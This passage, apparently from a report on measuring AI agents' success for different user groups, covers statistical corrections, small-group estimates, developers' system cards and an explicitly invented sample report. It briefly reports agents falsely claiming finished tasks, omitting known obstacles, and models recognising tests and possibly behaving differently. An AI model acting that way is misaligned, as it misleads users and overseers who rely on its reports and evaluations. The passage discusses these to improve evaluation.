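The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 42 tests, a result needs a p-value below about 0.0012. Only two of the 16, the losses from indirect and formal wording on the ToolTalk benchmark, had a p-value below 0.001. The correction keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it misses many real effects.

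The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It is meant to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results below a limit such as 5%. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is no more than 0.05 × r / 42. That result and all those before it in the ranking count as significant. All 16 would pass if their largest p-value were no more than 0.019.

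Reports by group can involve many tests. Comparing every pair among 11 languages takes 55 tests, and repeating this for five measures takes 275. Even if the languages did not differ, about 14 of those tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. A tester can avoid much of this problem by choosing a few main comparisons before seeing the data and treating the rest as leads to check in a new sample.

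### When groups combine several traits

Each added trait divides the data into smaller groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical dataset of 5,000 patients that includes 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 are over 80, and only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of age, gender and race have fewer than 25 people. If an agent succeeded for three people in a group of six, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 12% to 88%.

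*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that some groups are too small for any result to be significant. If an agent normally succeeds half the time, five failures in five attempts give a p-value of about 0.06. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected the same artificial gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling an undetected gap in a small group "unresolved" and looking for other evidence, such as how the system makes its decisions. For an agent, a tester could read the trajectories of six failed attempts and find that it kept misunderstanding the same phrase.

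Searching through many combinations of traits also makes false alarms likely. A common rule flags a combination if the agent does worse for it than for each of its traits alone. But if an agent's success rate is 8 points lower for speakers of one dialect and 6 points lower for older people, and neither trait changes the other's effect, the rate should be about 14 points lower for older speakers of that dialect, so the rule would flag that group. The combination has an effect of its own only if the loss differs from that sum, a difference statisticians call an interaction.

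*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) tested the common rule on artificial data that contained no interactions, and the rule wrongly flagged an average of 66 of 738 combinations. The paper's own method, which compares each combination with the sum of its traits' separate effects and corrects for the number of tests, flagged an average of 0.09. The paper studied language models' judgements of invented Indian people, not agents' success rates, but the flaw in the rule applies to both. A 14-point loss is just as large for the people affected when it is only the sum of the traits' separate effects, but knowing whether there is an interaction helps a developer decide whether to look for two causes or for one specific to the combination.

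In the dialect study, success among speakers of Standard American English was 2.9 points higher in the oldest group than in the youngest. If age made the same difference among AAVE speakers, success would rise from 41.0% in the youngest group to 43.9% in the oldest, but the oldest group's actual rate was 33.4%. This 10.5-point shortfall could be due to chance rather than a strong interaction between dialect and age. It combines the chance errors of four small groups, and under the earlier assumptions its margin of error is about 19 points either way. Estimating an interaction as precisely as an overall gap takes about four times as many people.

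Clustering can also create an apparent interaction. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed 4,282 snippets of speech from 105 people, taken from the 2020 study in which speech recognisers made more errors with Black speakers. When they treated the snippets as independent, race and gender appeared to interact (p < 0.001). When they averaged each speaker's snippets first, race and gender each still mattered, but there was no longer good evidence of an interaction.

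### Borrowing strength from other groups

A hierarchical model estimates all the groups together instead of one at a time. It assumes that their true success rates vary around a shared average, and moves each group's measured rate towards that average:

estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × shared average

w = variance between groups / (variance between groups + squared standard error of the group's own rate)

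A large group has a small standard error, so w is close to 1 and its estimate barely moves. A small group's estimate moves much further. For example, suppose the shared average is 60% and the true rates of the groups have a standard deviation of 5 points. Two groups both have a measured success rate of 45%:

| Independent attempts | Group's own rate | w | Hierarchical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
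| 400 | 45% | 0.80 | 48% |
| 20 | 45% | 0.17 | 57% |

Using data from other groups to estimate one group's success rate usually helps, because a very low rate in 20 attempts is often partly bad luck. In Herlihy and colleagues' tests, several methods that do this were much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer.

But if the agent's true success rate for the smaller group is only 45%, the model estimates a shortfall of less than 3 points instead of 15. Its 95% interval, about 49% to 66%, would exclude the true rate. The model treats the group as similar to the others until enough data show otherwise, but the groups with the least data may differ most. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of school assessments, warns that a rigid model can borrow too much from dissimilar groups. Reports should therefore show the group's observed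 success rate and number of attempts beside the model's estimate.

Relevant information about each group can improve estimates more than pooling itself does. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) estimated a model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 graded questions each. Moving every estimate towards a single average barely improved on separate estimates. Using earlier models' results on the same questions, and grouping related types of task, reduced the typical error from 8.2 to 5.9 points. For user groups, comparable information might include each group's mix of tasks or an AI grader's ratings of all conversations, including those no person has checked.

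NIST's guide recommends a related method, generalized linear mixed models. These can include separate terms for groups, people and tasks, so one analysis can handle both repeated attempts and small groups. NIST found that these models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but they rely on more assumptions, only some of which testers can check.

None of these models can correct a biased sample by itself. Kawano and colleagues simulated a company that grades rejected chatbot responses about twice as often as others, as might happen if reviewers concentrate on complaints. Grading more responses in the same way narrowed the intervals without removing the bias, so they contained the true satisfaction rating less and less often.

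## What do developers report now, and what would an adequate report contain?

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly report an agent's performance as one overall score per benchmark. They publish these scores on product pages and in system cards, which are similar to model cards but longer. When they report on languages or bias, the tests usually don't measure how well an agent serves different users.

### What the system cards contain

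Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers many agent benchmarks, including ones for operating a computer, legal work and business workflows. Its section on multilingual performance covers two multiple-choice tests: GMMLU, which was translated from English, and MILU, which was written for Indian languages. The card states that "output quality varies by language", but none of its headings refers to a test of agents by the user's language, dialect or disability. The languages in SWE-bench Multilingual, one of the agent benchmarks, are programming languages.

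A quiz tests whether a model understands a question in Telugu and knows the answer, but not whether an agent can find four products in a Telugu catalogue, which took Qwen 3.8 Max 158 searches.

The card's bias tests also leave this open. One of them, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, includes questions that can't be answered from the text, such as which of two people, one old and one young, is bad with computers. A model passes by answering that it can't tell. The same model might still fail to turn up the volume when an older user says "The sound is too low", because the test checks for bias about the people a question describes without specifying who is asking.

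The product page for the next version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives a single score per model for most agent benchmarks. Notes describe how much effort the model used and whether its safeguards were on, but the page doesn't break down results by user. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%. The 2.5-point difference is less than half the smallest gap that Kuang and colleagues found between high- and low-resource languages. The tasks were different, but a company with many Telugu-speaking customers could easily pick the wrong model from these scores.

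*OmnilingualGAIA2* reports similar gaps in two earlier cards. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 had multilingual results only for single questions, and the one for GPT-5.4 Thinking had none. The paper argues that developers should routinely report multilingual tests of agents.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for one group of users, people under 18. The scores measure how well the model follows OpenAI's rules for teenagers in six categories, including self-harm, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six.

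These scores compare how two models treat the same group, so they show progress but not a gap between teenagers and adults. They also measure safety, not whether teenagers get their tasks done. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases and warns that the scores don't estimate how often problems occur in ordinary use. No other user group appears in the table of contents headings for the chapters on safety, robustness, health, alignment and monitoring.

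Regulation may be one reason for these priorities. Anthropic has a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and for the code of practice on general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic says the framework sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risks, meaning very large-scale harms. A developer could assess and reduce those risks thoroughly without learning whether its agent works in a particular language, such as Thai.

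### Methods that developers already use for safety

Developers could report results by group using existing statistics. For one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), OpenAI gives a 95% confidence interval with each result. For attacks spread over several messages, OpenAI gives the model credit only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. This is the same measure as all-of-k success, and OpenAI could apply it to ordinary tasks in several languages.

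Anthropic is similarly careful about versions. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and the card states which version each test used. This matters for user groups because the safeguards block some harmless requests. On most Claude applications, requests that Fable 5.2's safeguards flag go to a less capable model. If the safeguards wrongly flagged requests more often in one language, its speakers would get the weaker model more often, and an overall score would barely show it.

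Both companies also check whether agents report their work honestly. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. OpenAI, however, found that its newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). Such omissions probably harm blind users more, so a report broken down by user group should also count how many false reports the users caught.

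### A sample report

The following report is for an imaginary shop's customer service agent. **All the numbers are invented.**

| Study | Details |
|---|---|
| Agent | Shop Assistant 3.2, text chat only, with the same model, instructions, tools and safety filter throughout (November 2–20, 2026) |
| Design | Assigned-task study with practice accounts |
| Participants | 150 sighted speakers of Standard American English, 150 sighted AAVE speakers, 150 sighted Spanish speakers, and 60 blind speakers of Standard American English who use a screen reader |
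| How groups were identified | Participants' own answers |
| Tasks | 40 exchanges, returns and order changes; each person did four, assigned at random |
| Translation | Two bilingual reviewers checked the Spanish instructions, catalogue and answer key |
| Not tested | Other languages, low vision, motor and cognitive disabilities, phone calls, people under 18 |

| Result | Standard American English | AAVE | Spanish | Blind users |
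|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 600 | 600 | 600 | 240 |
| Success rate (95% interval) | 82% (78–86) | 74% (70–78) | 70% (66–74) | 65% (58–72) |
| Gap from first column (95% interval) | – | 8 points (3–13) | 12 points (7–17) | 17 points (9–25) |
| All-of-3 success | 62% | 49% | 44% | 38% |
| Attempts with an omission | 10% | 14% | 17% | 20% |
| Attempts with an unwanted action | 3% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
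| False reports of success | 24 | 30 | 36 | 18 |
| False reports the user noticed | 18 | 22 | 26 | 5 |
| Attempts blocked by the safety filter (counted as failures) | 3 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Median time per completed task | 8 minutes | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Computing cost per completed task | 12 cents | 15 cents | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| Grader errors per 100 attempts checked: good results failed | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
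| Grader errors per 100 attempts checked: bad results passed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The intervals assume a correlation of 0.1 between one person's attempts, and they apply only to these 40 tasks.

Here, all-of-3 success is the estimated chance that three different members of a group all succeed at the same task, averaged over the tasks. It uses different people because one person can't do the same task three times under the same conditions. Each task had 15 attempts in the larger groups and six among blind users, enough to use Yao and colleagues' formula. The figure combines the agent's inconsistency with differences between people. To measure the agent's inconsistency alone, the shop could repeat the tasks with a simulated user and publish that result separately.

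### What the sample numbers mean

Grading errors account for part of the Spanish gap. In the 100 Spanish attempts that reviewers checked, the grader failed seven good results and passed two bad ones, so the true success rate is probably about 5 points higher than the measured one. The grader's errors on Standard American English attempts cancel out. Correcting for these errors reduces the gap from 12 points to 7.

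But with only 100 checks, the interval for the corrected gap runs from roughly −2 to 16 points. With 400 checks per group and the same error rates, it would run from about 1 to 13. The shop should check more Spanish attempts before it decides how much of the gap to attribute to the agent.

The reviewers have to check the whole grader, including its fixed rules. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, the AI grader agreed almost perfectly with people on the English attempts that depended on its judgement, but kappa was only 0.71 to 0.73 over all the English attempts, including those that fixed rules decided. The original grader's instructions also gave examples only in English, which could lead it to reject correct messages in other languages, so the researchers rewrote the instructions.

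The safety filter explains less of the Spanish gap. It blocked 12 attempts in Spanish and 3 in Standard American English. Even if all 15 would otherwise have succeeded, the filter would account for only 1.5 points of the gap.

Blind users have the lowest success rate, and they noticed only 5 of the agent's 18 false reports, compared with 18 of 24 for sighted speakers of Standard American English. These counts are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A better model might make fewer false reports. The shop could also help immediately by having the agent read back the changed order from the database, so that users don't have to look for it.

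A single ratio would leave out most of this. New York City's law on auditing hiring software uses ratios that assume a selection decision, which makes sense when an employer accepts or rejects each applicant. A shop's agent doesn't select anyone, but its success rates can still be compared as a ratio. For AAVE speakers that ratio would be 74/82, or 0.90, which would not show the wrong changes to people's orders, the false reports or the extra minutes.

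Reports should describe the agent in as much detail as the results. *OmnilingualGAIA2* ran most of its models in a program called OpenClaw but moved Kimi 2.6 to a different program because it scored close to zero in OpenClaw. A report that named only the model would be hard to interpret. Reports should also include a public list of corrections. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on some health tests 19 days after publishing the card because it had set up the tests incorrectly.

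### The cost of testing, and how often to repeat it

The sample study would take about 370 hours of participants' time, if most people need 40 minutes for four tasks and blind people need 70. At an assumed $25 an hour, that is about $9,250. Checking 400 of the grader's verdicts at six minutes each would add $1,000, and running the agent would cost about $240. Recruitment, translation and staff time would add more, perhaps much more than the payments. A small developer might not be able to afford this, but the developer of a leading model could. The sample study involves 2,040 attempts, while OpenAI tested Astra on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks to look for misaligned behaviour.

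Shops and model developers could also share the work. The developer can run public benchmarks in many languages, and the shop would then have to test only what is particular to its own agent, such as its catalogue, rules and customers. Meta's researchers have released the data and code for *OmnilingualGAIA2*, and they list several other multilingual benchmarks, including MASSIVE-Agents, which tests tool use in 52 languages. Translation needn't be very expensive for high-resource languages. The researchers translated with a freely available model, and when a second model revised the translations, it changed fewer than 9% of the text fields and brought no measurable improvement.

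Frequent releases are a harder problem than the cost of one study. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, 75 days after the card for GPT-6 Astra, so a study with 510 people could be out of date soon after publication.

A sensible compromise is to run the automated tests on every version and repeat the study with people less often, perhaps once a year or whenever the automated results change sharply. The report should state which version each figure comes from. Repeating the study less often leaves a risk that a new version gets worse for AAVE speakers in a way that simulated users don't reveal. A small study with the same tasks, perhaps 40 people per group, would catch only a very large decline.

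### Privacy and small groups

Developers can study volunteers who state their group and use practice accounts, so they don't need to label every customer. Such a study creates a few hundred sensitive records, which the researchers can delete. Some developers may object that they don't know their users' dialects or disabilities and shouldn't try to find out. That is a good argument against guessing from customers' messages, but a much weaker one against studying volunteers.

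Companies already infer some user characteristics for other purposes. For example, OpenAI applies its rules for teenagers to users it knows or predicts are under 18. Protecting children may justify predicting age, but it doesn't follow that reporting reliability by user group justifies predicting which users are blind.

Figures for very small groups may be too uncertain to use or may identify people. The best solution is often to recruit more people from those groups. Blind people make up 12% of the participants in the sample study, probably far more than their share of the shop's customers. If the shop had recruited in proportion to its customers, it might have had only a few blind participants. The sample doesn't need to resemble the customer base because its purpose is to compare groups, but the shop would have to reweight the results before using them to estimate success for all customers.

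A success rate for a group of five or six people could expose individuals, and readers would take the figure too seriously. It is better to leave that cell in the table empty and list the group as not adequately tested. The shop could then describe what went wrong, with the individuals' permission.

### Will developers tune agents to the published groups?

A developer that publishes results for Spanish has a reason to improve its agent's Spanish. But it could raise the score without improving the service, for example by training on the test tasks, or it could neglect languages it doesn't report on.

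Testers could guard against this by adapting a method from OpenAI's jailbreak tests. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to create training data, so success on those prompts is better evidence of general robustness. A tester could keep half the tasks secret and write new ones for each report. An outside organization could also choose one or two extra languages after the developer has finished the model. If the agent does well in Spanish but badly in a comparable, unannounced language, the developer has probably tuned it to improve the results in the table.

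Secret tasks don't help if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Tests with people may look more like ordinary use than scripted tests do, but a model could still recognise them from the practice accounts. The shop should therefore compare the study's results with complaints and repeat contacts from real customers, even though those records are incomplete.

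### Will better models close the gaps anyway?

Better models have raised success rates quickly. On AutomationBench, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. If progress continues at this rate, a developer might reasonably prefer to spend money on the next model rather than on measuring the faults of the current one.

But a gap can grow while everyone's results improve, as it did among the stronger Qwen models. If AutomationBench's two scores were the success rates in English, and the rate in another language stayed at 80% of the English rate, the gap would widen from 6.3 to 10.3 points.

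Gaps between English and other languages must eventually shrink on tasks where agents' success rate is close to 100% in English and keeps improving in the other languages. That may happen soon for simple requests, such as looking up an order. It will probably take longer for new, harder tasks, because developers keep giving agents work that the agents can only just do in English. Better models won't correct a shop's mistranslated catalogue or make its confirmation messages readable by a screen reader.

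Developers who expect the gaps to close could publish the same table for two successive versions, with the same tasks and groups. If the gaps have closed, they can drop the easy tasks from later reports and spend the money on harder tasks or untested groups.
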